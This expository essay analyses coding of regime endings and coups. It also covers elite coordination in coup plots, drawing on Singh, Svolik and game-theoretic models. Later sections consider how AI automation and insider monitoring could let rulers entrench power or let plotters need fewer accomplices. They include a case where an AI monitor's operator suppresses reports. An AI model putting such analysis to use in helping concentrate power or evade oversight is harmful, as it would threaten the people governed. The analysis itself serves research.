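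Geddes and colleagues code Iran from 1925 to 1979 as a single regime, which began when Reza Shah founded the Pahlavi monarchy and ended when his son fled the country. Djuve and colleagues divide the same years into three regimes. The first ends with the British and Soviet invasion of 1941. The second ends in August 1953, when a CIA-backed coup removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq. They argue that Mosaddeq was an elected leader with real power, and that the personal monarchy after the coup was too different to count as the same regime. The third ends with the shah's flight on 16 January 1979, and a short transitional regime then lasts until the Islamic Republic was declared on 1 April.

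Iran's 1953 coup was partly an elite split, since the shah and his prime minister were fighting over who would govern. In one dataset the coup ends a regime, and in another it falls in the middle of a regime that lasted another 25 years. Up to the shah's flight, the first dataset records three regime endings in Iran, including one by coup, while the second records one ending and no coups. Djuve (2021), in *Regime Transitions Revisited*, concedes that almost all thresholds for what counts as a regime ending are somewhat arbitrary.

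Coders can also disagree about the history itself. A second person recoded six Latin American countries, most of which the team expected to be especially hard to code. The two coders agreed on both the date and the cause of the ending for 39 of 52 regimes, and on the date but not the cause for another five. So they disagreed about the cause of about one in nine of the endings to which they gave the same date.

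### Coups that leave the regime in place

*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright 2021) introduced the Colpus dataset because no global list of coups recorded who carried them out and what they wanted. Colpus separates coups that change the regime from those that only reshuffle its leaders. An appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) gives the rules for an earlier dataset that draws the same distinction. At least one plotter must be a serving member of the military or security services, and the plotters must either move forces against the leader or publicly announce his removal. A coup in which one officer replaces another and the regime does not collapse counts as reshuffling even if the new leader promises elections, because nobody yet knows whether he will hold them.

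Of 78 successful coups in dictatorships between 1970 and 2006, 40 were reshuffling coups and 38 ended the regime. The reshuffling coups include Zine El Abidine Ben Ali's removal of President Habib Bourguiba of Tunisia in 1987. Those that ended the regime include the coups against Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti in 1986 and Moussa Traoré of Mali in 1991, both of which followed mass protests.

Nearly half of these coups ended the regime, compared with the earlier rough estimate of a third for all removals by insiders. Part of the gap arises because that estimate also counts removals in which the military took no part. The military took part in 82.5 percent of the removals by insiders in Svolik's data, or about 169 of 205, and the roughly 70 coups that ended regimes are 41 percent of those 169. Civilians have seldom removed a dictator without soldiers, so there are few precedents for a ruling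 group whose members have no soldiers to call on.

Failed coups are harder to classify, because researchers must judge what the plotters would have done if they had won. In 1970, Haitian Coast Guard ships shelled the presidential palace. The researchers classed this as an attempt to change the regime, partly because the officer in charge came from a service that the ruling Duvalier family had sidelined. They also flag an alleged coup as a possible excuse to remove rivals if the leader is the only source of evidence and his opponents accuse him of staging it.

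Even the list of coups is unsettled. The Cline Center added 67 events to its coup dataset in one update and found 47 of them by checking Colpus, another coup dataset.

### Romania, Tunisia and Egypt

In all three countries, crowds demanded that the ruler go and the army did not save him, but the same label does not fit all three equally well. In Romania in 1989, soldiers stopped using force against the protesters. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* does not count a refusal to shoot as a coup, and this favours the label "popular uprising". But Ion Iliescu, a former senior Communist whom Ceaușescu had pushed aside, then took over with the army's support. Someone who thinks Iliescu and the generals decided the outcome could call it a coup.

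Ben Ali fled Tunisia in January 2011 after weeks of protest. Signals from within his own security establishment helped persuade him to go, but its members did not take power. Djuve classifies this as a change dominated by forces outside the leadership, and Kiflemariam and Knutsen call it a nonviolent revolution.

A month later, Egypt's Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, led by the defence minister, Mohamed Hussein Tantawi, and the chief of staff, Sami Annan, took power from Hosni Mubarak. That fits the definition of a coup, although the crowds had played much the same part as in Tunisia. The Center for Systemic Peace records resignations amid demonstrations separately from coups, so a coder who took Mubarak's resignation at face value could put Egypt in that category instead.

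A coder also has to decide whether Egypt's regime ended in February 2011. Mubarak was a former officer and other officers replaced him, which suggests a reshuffling coup within the same regime. Under Geddes and colleagues' definition, the regime could then have ended in 2012, when an opponent, Mohamed Morsi, won the presidential election and took office. The single label would be a lost election, which omits the roles of the protesters and the generals. The version of their data that stops at the end of 2010 lists the regimes in Tunisia and Egypt as still in power.

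### Endgame coups

Political scientists call a military takeover during a mass uprising an endgame coup. To find them, researchers first listed 77 uprisings against dictatorships between 1945 and 2014. Each had to involve more than 50,000 people or 3 percent of the population, draw in more than one social group and target the ruler. It also had to last at least a week, unless repression or a resignation cut it short. The military attempted a coup in 22 of these uprisings and succeeded every time. It did not try in the other 55, so even very large crowds usually did not lead officers to seize power.

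Members of the military leadership carried out 18 of the 22 coups. They typically removed the leader to protect their own positions and the rest of the regime, as the generals did in Egypt. One exception was Burkina Faso in 2014, where Isaac Zida, the deputy commander of the presidential guard, sidelined the country's top officers. The leaders who fell to endgame coups had been in office for almost ten years on average, nearly twice as long as those who fell to other coups.

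Researchers disagree about what follows an endgame coup. Political freedom later declined sharply after 41 percent of endgame coups and 34 percent of other coups, but with at most 22 endgame coups, the difference is one or two cases. *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch, 2023) finds that democratization is more likely when a coup coincides with mass mobilization. Both findings could be right, since a country can become more democratic after a coup and then lose those gains, as Egypt did between 2011 and 2013.

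### Protests that lead rulers to change the regime

Protests can also help end a regime without driving anyone from office. *Citizen Action and Elite Responses* (Djuve and Knutsen 2025) examines how often incumbents changed the regime themselves after protests, using records of opposition campaigns and the Historical Regimes Data for 173 countries from 1900 to 2019. The estimates account for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes from year to year, and factors such as income, population, and the regime's age and level of democracy. The chance of a change led by incumbents was under 2 percent in an ordinary year and between 3 and 5 percent in a year that followed mass mobilization.

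Nonviolent movements preceded changes of every kind, including democratizing ones. Violent movements typically preceded only changes that did not bring democracy, such as self-coups, though this evidence is less robust. Djuve and Knutsen suggest that rulers may offer reforms to prevent a revolution, or may use the disorder to take more power.

In such cases the label names the rulers as the cause, although a crowd may have prompted them to act. Djuve argues that protests more often signal a threat to rulers than topple them. But rulers also change regimes without a preceding mass campaign. Suppose one year in ten follows a mass campaign, and the chance of a change is 4 percent in those years and 1.8 percent in others. Over 1,000 years of observations, we would expect four changes after campaigns and about 16 without them. The results also don't show whether protests divided the rulers or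 people protested because they saw that the rulers were already divided.

### Splits without an uprising

The label a dataset gives to a regime's end does not show whether the ruling group would have split without pressure from below. Suppose that ten regimes fall only because crowds fill the streets and the generals then desert the leader. One researcher could defensibly record ten uprisings and another ten coups, though none of the regimes would have fallen without the crowds. Recording both causes gives more information but still does not show whether a regime would have survived if one of them had been absent.

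It is more useful to compare coups that happened during uprisings with coups that did not. Senior military officers made about 42 percent of the 475 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2018, or roughly 200. Only 18 of the endgame coups came from such officers, so they tried to seize power about 180 times without a mass uprising on the scale of the 77 uprisings. This is good evidence that people near the top fall out even when no mass uprising forces them to choose sides, though the total includes coups against elected governments.

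Some of these officers may still have been reacting to a smaller protest, a rebellion or fear of future unrest. No mass uprising was under way in 1987 when Ben Ali had doctors declare Bourguiba unfit to rule, but Bourguiba had been pressing for the execution of Islamist leaders, which might have provoked one.

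## Whether a threat from the population unites or divides rulers

Fear of an uprising, even one that never comes, can keep rulers together because a quarrel would be dangerous, or it can divide them over whether to shoot, bargain or sacrifice the leader. If AI removed the threat of an uprising, rulers could become more or less united, depending largely on which effect had been stronger.

### Fear as a reason to stay together

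In *Ordering Power* (2010), the political scientist Dan Slater compared seven countries in Southeast Asia and argued that the strongest dictatorships there rested on "protection pacts", in which officials, business owners and religious or ethnic leaders accept a more powerful state and pay it more tax because they expect it to protect them from mass unrest. Slater thought they would do this only if the unrest seemed persistent and beyond the control of a weaker government. In Malaysia, a communist insurgency and riots between Malays and Chinese frightened the urban elite, which backed the ruling coalition for decades. In the Philippines, the communist rebellion of the 1940s and 1950s stayed mostly in the countryside. When Ferdinand Marcos later claimed to be saving the country from revolution, much of the elite was unconvinced, and he had to win support with favours. Business leaders, bishops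 and part of the army deserted him in 1986.

Seven countries are too few to settle the matter, but Levitsky and Way's *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (2022) makes a related argument about regimes around the world. It studies social revolutions, in which a mass movement violently overthrows the old regime and then tries to remake society by force. The attempt usually provokes a civil war or a foreign attack. Regimes that survive emerge with a cohesive elite, a loyal army and few organised rivals. Their leaders also develop a "siege mentality" and tend to regard open dissent as treason.

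Levitsky and Way count only 20 revolutionary regimes since 1900, including those in Russia, China, Cuba and Iran. They estimate that 71 percent of revolutionary regimes survived for at least thirty years, compared with 19 percent of other autocracies. If the risk of collapse were constant, it would be about 1.1 percent a year for revolutionary regimes and 5.4 percent for the rest. The statistical work behind these figures is in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020), which covers all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* gives average lifespans of nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and 15 years for the others.

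The gap could have causes other than fear. Most revolutionary regimes have strong ruling parties, and when they are compared only with other party regimes, their yearly risk of collapse is a little under half as high, rather than a fifth. Levitsky and Way reply that these parties were often weak at first and grew strong through the conflict. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, offer a different explanation. Rebel leaders have to give their commanders real authority to win battles, and after years of fighting together the two sides can trust each other's promises to share power. If Meng and Paine are right, such rulers might stay united even after the threat has gone.

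The revolutionary governments of Bolivia, Guinea-Bissau and Algeria moderated their programmes and so provoked weaker resistance. The military overthrew only two of the 20 regimes, those in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, and the Algerian regime suffered palace coups. This fits the idea that a serious threat keeps rulers together. But the leaders in these countries also lacked a shared ideology, which could explain both the moderation and the splits.

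Levitsky and Way call an elite cohesive if its senior figures rarely go over to the opposition, even in a crisis, though they may still fight one another. By this standard, Stalin's Soviet Union was highly cohesive. In June 1941, days after the German invasion, a few members of the Politburo went uninvited to see Stalin at his country house. According to one account, they found him slumped in an armchair, apparently expecting arrest. They left him in power, although he had ignored repeated warnings of the attack and had purged 90 percent of the top military officials a few years earlier. In the 1920s, fear of foreign enemies had also discouraged Trotsky and other dissidents from openly opposing Stalin when they might still have succeeded.

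A shared threat can therefore protect the regime while helping the leader defeat his co-rulers. Without such a threat, co-rulers might resist a power grab sooner. Open splits would then be more common, but perhaps fewer leaders would become established autocrats.

The source of the threat also matters. The Bolsheviks fought armies that Britain, France, Japan and the United States supported, and Cuba's leaders feared an American invasion. An automated state might have nothing to fear from its own people but still face foreign rivals with their own AI, which could be enough to sustain a siege mentality. Slater's cases are more relevant to threats from the population, because the unrest in them was mainly domestic.

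According to Levitsky and Way, elite cohesion fades faster than the other strengths of revolutionary regimes. As threats recede and the founders die, ambition and patronage increasingly replace ideology and fear. China still had its founders in 1989, when the Tiananmen Square protests at first divided the leadership. The party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed martial law. But veterans of the civil war saw the protests as a life-or-death struggle and helped unite the party behind a crackdown, and Zhao lost his post.

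### Soldiers who could turn on their rulers

A threat from the population also makes rulers arm people who could depose them. An army strong enough to protect a ruler is strong enough to overthrow him, but a weak army leaves him exposed to everyone else. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. On the traditional view, a greater threat makes coups more likely because it forces the ruler to strengthen the army.

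McMahon and Slantchev (*The Guardianship Dilemma*, 2015) object that a general who seizes power must also face the threat. In their model, a ruler appoints a general and gives him forces, and the general decides whether to attempt a coup. Whoever wins must then defeat a foreign or domestic threat from outside the government. The odds in both fights follow Tullock's formula with *m* set to 1.

Suppose that being ruler is worth 1 to the general, his present job is worth 0.5, and attempting a coup costs him 0.1. His forces are three times as strong as the ruler's guard, so he would win a coup 75 percent of the time. The result depends on what else he would have to fight:

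| Outside threat | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 | Coup |
| As strong as his forces | 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25 | 0.75 × 1/2 − 0.1 = 0.275 | Coup |
| Twice as strong as his forces | 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.17 | 0.75 × 1/3 − 0.1 = 0.15 | Loyalty |

A serious threat makes the general less likely to enjoy what he seizes, but it doesn't reduce what he loses by staging the coup. In this example, he stays loyal if the threat is at least one and a half times as strong as his forces.

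If the ruler knows how large the threat is, he can always keep the general loyal by limiting his forces, though they may then be too weak to defeat the threat. Coups occur in the model when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a large threat may give the general a large army, and if the threat is in fact small, the general will use the army against him. McMahon and Slantchev therefore blame coups on uncertainty about threats, not on the threats themselves. They also cite two studies that found coups less likely when a country was involved in a war or a crisis. That fits the model, but it could also be because leaders who fear a coup avoid wars.

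McMahon and Slantchev set aside the case in which the threat is negligible, because a ruler would then have little reason to appoint a general. But AI could make the threat negligible in a country that already has generals. In the example, the general's job would then have to be worth at least 0.65 to him, instead of 0.5, to keep him loyal. A leader might therefore be in the most danger during a transition in which the population could no longer rebel successfully but human commanders still had their forces.

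Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can be disloyal without staging a coup, by standing aside while a popular uprising or a rebellion removes the ruler. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to fight for the old ruler. Paine concludes that they will be loyal only against radical movements that threaten everyone in the regime. Officers have reason to fear such movements, since nearly all the revolutionary governments in Levitsky and Way's cases built entirely new armies. Egypt's generals had much less to fear from the crowds of 2011, and they abandoned Mubarak.

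Paine's argument helps to reconcile the evidence that threats unite rulers with the evidence that threats divide them. If an uprising would destroy the whole elite, its members have reason to defend one another. If it would cost only the leader his position, the others can save themselves by removing him. The effect of automation would then depend on what the rulers had feared before. It would remove a reason for unity in a group that had stayed together out of fear of revolution, but a reason for division in a group whose members might have removed the leader to appease a crowd.

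### Protest as a signal to insiders

Discontented insiders may also take protests as a sign that it is time to act. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, start from the problem that elites and ordinary citizens both hesitate to move against a leader unless enough others will join them. Citizens know things about the government that the elite may not, and a large protest pools this information and makes it public.

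Suppose any three of five ministers could remove the leader, and all five privately think he should go. A secret police report on public anger helps little, because a minister who reads it cannot be sure the others have read it or believe it. But if a crowd fills the main square, each minister sees it and knows the others have seen it too. Even a minister who doubts that the protesters represent the country may join a plot because he expects his colleagues to be impressed. Casper and Tyson find that elites "overreact" to protests in this sense, giving them more weight than the information alone would justify.

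If the argument is right, protests should lead to coups more often where the press is free to report them, and Casper and Tyson find this pattern in their data. But the pattern could have another cause. Researchers often learn of protests from news reports, so they may miss more of them in countries with censorship, which would make the link with coups look weaker there. *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, a study of protests and coups between 1951 and 2005, adds that protests make foreign governments less likely to punish the plotters. It predicted that the effects would be strongest for protests that were nonviolent or close to the capital.

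Insiders may also respond to a protest because they fear it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, give the examples of Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria and Omar al-Bashir of Sudan, whose own supporters removed them in 2019 after weeks of protest. Removing them reduced the danger of revolution and preserved the supporters' access to power. It is hard to tell whether insiders are acting on this fear or on the signal that Casper and Tyson describe, but automation would remove both if it ended mass protest.

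This would probably prevent only a limited number of coups. Dahl and Gleditsch found that 13 percent of coups happened in the same calendar year as popular mobilization, and about 40 percent within a four-year window of it. Even if none of those coups would have happened without the mobilization, 87 percent of all coups would remain by the first measure and about 60 percent by the second. Some of the remaining plotters may have acted because they expected unrest later, but some of the coups that coincided with protests would surely have happened anyway, and a coup can itself bring people onto the streets.

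Plotters within the elite sometimes encourage protests themselves. When Robert Mugabe at first refused to resign as president of Zimbabwe in 2017, the army encouraged people to demonstrate against him. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that the army and the elite had stayed loyal to Mugabe through the collapse of the economy, and turned on him because his health was failing and they feared that his wife would succeed him. This dispute within the elite could have arisen without any threat from the population, but the crowds gave the generals another way to press him to resign.

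Crowds can also help a leader. Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin point out in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* that citizens may protest to restore a ruler after a palace coup. A ruler who fears his colleagues may therefore gain from a freer press, even though it also helps people organise against him. In August 1991, crowds in Moscow helped defeat the plot against Gorbachev. If the plotters had controlled an automated security service, they would have had little to fear from those crowds.

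### How leaders respond to each threat

Leaders usually act to prevent revolts and coups. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a leader who fears revolution will try to win people over by widening the "winning coalition", the group whose support keeps the leader in office. A leader who fears a coup will instead shrink the coalition by purging supporters. If these measures work, the revolt or coup never happens, so the record of revolts and coups understates how much the threat of them affects politics.

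Bueno de Mesquita and Smith test this in two stages. They first estimate the risks of a revolution, a coup and a change of leader in each country and year, using protests, economic conditions, existing institutions, and the leader's health and time in office. They then compare these risks with how the size of the coalition changed from the year before to two years after, using 7,269 country-years in 162 countries.

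In the main results, a rise of ten percentage points in the estimated risk of revolution was associated with an expansion of the coalition by about 1.4 percent of the full scale, and the same rise in the estimated risk of a coup with a contraction of about 3.9 percent. Actual revolutions had no consistent effect. Actual coups were associated with a contraction of 5 to 6 percent, but that association disappeared when Bueno de Mesquita and Smith let the effects differ between large and small coalitions. In that version, the estimated risk of revolution was still associated with expansion in small and medium-sized coalitions, and the estimated risk of a coup with contraction, mainly in medium-sized ones.

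Another result supports the idea that leaders act in advance. Among leaders who kept power, those who had faced a higher risk of removal saw much larger changes to their countries' institutions. Among those who lost power, the risk made little difference to the size of these changes, perhaps because they had failed to respond to it.

These effects are fairly small, and we can learn less from them about ruling groups than the word "coalition" suggests. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's measure combines the independence of election monitors, the freedom of opposition parties, the barriers to forming a party, and whether rulers come to power through a family, the army or a single party. It does not count supporters, so a dictator could change his country's score by banning every opposition party without removing anyone from his council. The sample also includes democracies. Because protests raise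 the estimated risk of revolution, a country where protesters won reforms directly could look like one where the leader had acted to prevent a revolt.

If AI ended the danger of revolution but left some danger of a coup, a leader would have one less reason to bring people into the ruling group but would still have a reason to push them out. Purging them may itself make a coup more likely. Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, studied all authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2004 and found that coups were more likely where leaders purged insiders and less likely where there was an elected legislature. They argue that purges lose a leader support and that a legislature gives powerful people somewhere to bargain. But leaders may also purge insiders because they already expect a coup, which would produce the same correlation even if purges didn't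 cause coups.

### What would change without the threat

Removing the mass threat would have at least three effects on splits at the top, and they do not all point the same way:

| Effect on the rulers | Likely result | Evidence that could show its size |
|---|---|---|
| They lose a reason to stay together | More splits | Whether the same rulers quarrel more after a domestic threat fades |
| Insiders lose a public signal for acting against the leader | Fewer splits | Whether plots become rarer after a government stops protests or blocks news of them |
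| They no longer need human soldiers who could turn on them | Fewer mutinies; unclear for co-rulers | Whether leaders are safer from colleagues when foreign troops guard the regime |

The loss of human soldiers could have the largest effect, since the military took part in more than four-fifths of the removals by insiders in Svolik's data. But an automated state would still have guardians, because somebody would command the machines that kept the population from being a threat.

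If the leader alone controlled the machines, his co-rulers might lose every reason to be loyal and still be unable to remove him. If several members shared control, the loss of a common enemy would matter much more, because each would still have the means to fight. Fighting would also be less risky for them, since the population could not take advantage of it. Alexander's successors were in roughly that position, and they fought one another for decades.

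Evidence for comparing these effects is hard to find. When a threat fades, the founding generation is often dying out as well, so either change could explain a rise in quarrels. A government that can suppress protest is probably also good at catching plotters.

Every regime in these studies ruled over people who might revolt, so any claim about rulers who face no mass threat is an extrapolation. The closest cases may be regimes that a foreign army protected from their own people. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in East Germany in June 1953 and remained in the country. The party's leaders went on competing for power, and in 1971 Erich Honecker, after securing Leonid Brezhnev's support, forced out Walter Ulbricht, who had led the party since its early years. East Germany's rulers competed for Brezhnev's favour because they could not take command of the Soviet army, whereas co-rulers in an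 automated state might be able to seize the machines that protect them.

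## Coups as coordination problems, and what monitoring insiders would change

Honecker secured Brezhnev's backing before he moved against Ulbricht. Most plotters have no such guarantee, and people are reluctant to join a plot they expect to fail, even if they would like it to succeed. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers join the side they expect to win, so plotters succeed by making their victory look certain. AI monitoring of everyone in the ruling group could make recruits harder to find, but AI could also reduce the number of recruits a plot needs.

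### Joining the side that will win

Singh treats a coup attempt as a coordination game, in which each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains. Suppose plotters have seized the presidential palace, and two commanders have yet to take a side. Commander A would like the plotters to win and Commander B would like the government to survive. Both care even more about ending up on the same side, because a divided army could mean civil war. With invented payoffs, their choices look like this:

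| | B joins the plotters | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins the plotters** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | Both get 0 |
| **A backs the government** | Both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

The outcome is stable if both commanders join the plotters or both back the government, because a commander who switched sides alone would be worse off. If B thinks that A will join the plotters with probability *p*, joining them is worth 2*p* to B and backing the government is worth 3(1 − *p*). When *p* is above 0.6, B joins a coup he would prefer to see fail. Similarly, A abandons a coup he favours if he thinks B is less than 40 percent likely to join.

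Plotters therefore try to change what officers believe about one another. They seize the main radio station and announce that almost the whole army is with them and that any resistance is minor. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book. The announcement may be false at first but become true because officers believe it.

Singh also uses the theory to explain why the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin. As Orbach (2017) summarises the argument in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey and called off an attack on the parliament building. On this account, the crowds in Moscow mattered mainly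 because they influenced what officers expected.

### Ghana and the rank of the plotters

Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016) quotes Naunihal Singh, who spent 300 hours talking with participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana. He found no reason to think that military factions hold back when public opinion is against them. Most officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side and did not want to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause. In an interview with Democracy Paradox, *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he adds that officers dread starting a civil war, as the unresolved Spanish coup of 1936 did.

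The book examines seven Ghanaian coup attempts between 1967 and 1981. In 1967 the conspirators took control of the flow of information, and the confusion discouraged senior officers from opposing them. The attempt collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the conspirators. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, thinks Singh has chosen a poor example, since loyalty seems to have mattered more than control of information.

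Singh counted 471 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 succeeded. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* (Hale 2018) reports the success rates by rank. Coups from the top of the military, usually led by generals, succeeded almost 70 percent of the time. The rate was just over 40 percent for majors and colonels in the middle, and under 30 percent for junior officers and ordinary soldiers at the bottom. Singh argues that generals succeed more often because they can more easily convince others that the outcome is already settled.

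Rank is an imperfect guide to who belongs to a ruling group. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) separate officers who are part of the political elite from those for whom the army is mainly a job. Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser led two coups as a colonel. They count him as an outsider in 1952, when he helped overthrow the monarchy, and as an insider in 1954, when he was in the junta and pushed aside its leader, General Naguib. Between 1950 and 2017, insiders succeeded in 76.4 percent of their coup attempts and outsiders in 29 percent.

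Unlike Svolik's totals, these figures help separate splits among co-rulers from mutinies by agents. Elite officers made 191 of the 477 attempts in the data. Their success rate implies that they carried out about 146 of the 229 successful coups, or 64 percent. Some of these coups overthrew elected governments, in which a chief of staff is not a co-ruler, so the share cannot be applied directly to dictatorships. It still suggests that most successful military coups came from people near the top.

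Obedient machines would prevent coups from below, the only kind that Albrecht and colleagues could link to democracy. They found that a coup attempt by outsiders roughly doubled the likelihood of a democratic transition within about two years, while one by elite officers had no significant effect.

Success rates also depend on who decides to try. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* (2026) that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution, so success rates reflect the risk plotters accept more than the government's strength. Generals might succeed more often partly because they have more to lose and wait for better odds.

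### Coups as battles or as votes

An older account treats a coup as a small battle. Orbach associates it with Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État*, a handbook that emphasises secrecy, speed and tactical skill. On this account, generals succeed because they command more troops, and Sutton points out that Singh's figures on rank fit this explanation too. Singh replies that each side wants to govern the country rather than ruin it, so the losers usually surrender or flee before much fighting.

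Some evidence from Turkey supports him. In February 1962 Colonel Talat Aydemir had the backing of crucial units in the capital and seemed about to seize the presidential complex. But the chief of the general staff and most of the armed forces opposed him, and Hale writes that Aydemir backed down rather than provoke a civil war. Aslan also found that the coordination account fitted well after studying that attempt and three others in *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed* (2020).

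Orbach is more sympathetic to a third account, in which a coup resembles an election among people with power. He accepts much of Singh's theory but thinks it gives too little weight to belief. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not turn against him while he lived, so the plotters' claims of universal support lost credibility once people knew he had survived. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers were starting to lean towards the rebels when the emperor ordered the army to crush them. His order decided the outcome because officers regarded his authority as divine. Orbach adds that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from one country.

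All three accounts assume that soldiers can choose, and automation would affect each account differently. Drones would not pick a side based on who was likely to win or whether the rebels were right. If one person could command all the machines, a coup would be a contest to take that person's place, and nobody else's expectations would matter much. If the machines acted only with the approval of several co-rulers, they would face the same choice as the two commanders in the table, and Singh's theory would apply to that council instead of an army.

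The table does not show which of its two stable outcomes will occur. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses a version of the game that predicts a single outcome. Each potential plotter has a slightly different impression of how strong the regime is, and the coup succeeds if a large enough share of them join. Let *b* be what a participant gains from a successful coup and *k* what he loses from a failed one. If everyone's impressions are very accurate, the coup succeeds whenever the share it needs is below *b*/(*b* + *k*).

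If the gain equals the loss, the limit is one half. If a monitoring system let the regime identify and punish every participant, the loss might rise to four times the gain, and a coup would succeed only if the share it needed was less than one fifth. AI could therefore protect a ruler by raising the loss from a failed coup and endanger him by lowering the share that a plotter needs. The formula is best taken as an illustration, because laboratory experiments mentioned by Baker and colleagues found only limited support for this way of predicting which outcome people reach.

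### How many people a plot needs

A plot can also fail because someone reports it before it starts. Suppose a plotter approaches *n* people, and each reports him with probability *q*, independently of the others. The plot stays secret with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ:

| People approached | *q* = 5% | *q* = 15% | *q* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| 3 | 86% | 61% | 34% |
| 10 | 60% | 20% | 3% |
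| 30 | 21% | Under 1% | Under 0.01% |

Monitoring would raise *q*, because a system might detect the conversation, or the person approached might report it for fear that the system would. Automation would lower *n*, because a plotter would not need anyone to drive tanks or guard prisoners. If a plot went from ten people at 5 percent each to one person at 30 percent, its chance of staying secret would rise from 60 to 70 percent. If the plotter needed two people, the chance would fall to 49 percent. With these numbers, monitoring protects the ruler unless automation is so complete that one accomplice is enough.

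Generals already benefit from a low *n*. Hale notes that when the top commanders organise a coup together, the officers below them carry out orders. The generals have to trust one another, but they need not recruit every captain. This is another reason, apart from messaging, why coups from the top might succeed more often.

There is little direct evidence on how many plots monitoring stops. Baker and colleagues use records of 839 country-years with coup activity between 1950 and 2021. In 198 of them the attempt was a conspiracy with little participation, and all 198 failed. The dataset may reserve this category for plots that the government stopped early, which would have failed by definition, so the figure may not show that small plots are hopeless. Singh suggests that governments with effective institutions, such as those of Britain and Saudi Arabia, would probably catch a plot long before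 it surfaced. He also says that nobody knows whether this is why such countries have so few coups, because their governments also have more legitimacy.

The formula becomes misleading if one AI system does all the monitoring. Ten human informers may each fail for different reasons, but a single system could catch all ten conversations or none. Suppose that monitoring reduces a ten-person plot's chance of staying secret to 3 percent, but that there is a 20 percent chance that the system's operator is one of the plotters and can suppress its reports. The plot's overall chance of staying secret is then about 22 percent, nearly all of it due to the possibility that the operator is a plotter.

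False accusations would create another danger. Suppose a system screens 1,000 officials, of whom ten are plotting. It catches nine of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the loyal officials, or about 20 people. More than two-thirds of the accused would be innocent. In Capozza's model, selective terror protects a regime, while indiscriminate terror can topple it. An official who expects to be purged even if he is loyal has less to lose by joining a plot. A ruler would therefore need an accurate monitor, and officials would have to believe it was accurate.

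### Whom the monitor serves

A monitor that reports only to the leader would make the power grabs in Svolik's theory easier, because he would learn his allies' plans without disclosing his own. He could tell which ally was too isolated to resist, take that ally's ministry or budget, and find out at once whether the others had begun to discuss it.

A monitor that reported to all the co-rulers could have the opposite effect. It could show them each appointment, payment or change in command as the leader made it, so that they could object while they were still strong enough to remove him. But if it also alerted the leader whenever two co-rulers met to discuss him, they would see him taking more power and be unable to organise against him. Co-rulers who wanted protection would do better with a system that recorded uses of power but not their conversations.

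Even then, the co-rulers would have to agree to act. One who knew everything about a power grab still wouldn't know whether the others would join him, which is the problem in the payoff table. A report that reached all of them at once would help, much as a crowd in the main square can serve as a signal to insiders.

In many dictatorships, the leader and co-rulers left the monitoring to a security chief, who then knew more than anyone about who was discontented and could decide what to pass on.

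### Security chiefs as rivals

After Stalin died in March 1953, his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, took charge of an enlarged Interior Ministry that controlled the ordinary police, the secret police and troops. His colleagues feared that he would use it against them. Khrushchev later said he had sounded out the other members of the Presidium one at a time. He and the head of government, Georgy Malenkov, also needed armed men outside Beria's ministry, so they turned to the army.

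On 26 June the members denounced Beria at a meeting in the Kremlin. Marshal Georgy Zhukov and other officers, who had been waiting nearby, came in and arrested him, and army units moved into Moscow in case his own troops tried to free him. A special court sentenced him to death in December, and an officer shot him the same day. Much of the story comes from the memoirs of the winners, who disagree about who took the lead, but by most accounts the arrest surprised Beria.

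Beria's surveillance network did not save him from a plot that involved most of the Soviet leadership and a group of officers. An automated ministry that obeyed him might have, since it could have watched every member of the Presidium without relying on informers who might have wanted him gone. His colleagues survived because he controlled the information but only some of the troops. If the same automated system had also controlled the army, they would have had nobody to arrest him.

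In October 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the director of South Korea's intelligence agency, shot President Park Chung-hee dead at a private dinner. Kim needed only a few of his own men to kill the president and his bodyguards, but he had not won over the army, which arrested him within hours. His small plot stayed secret but failed to give him power, because nobody followed him afterwards. General Chun Doo-hwan, who headed the army's security command, took charge of the investigation. He used his powers as investigator and the support of fellow officers to have the army's chief of staff arrested that December, and he went on to become president.

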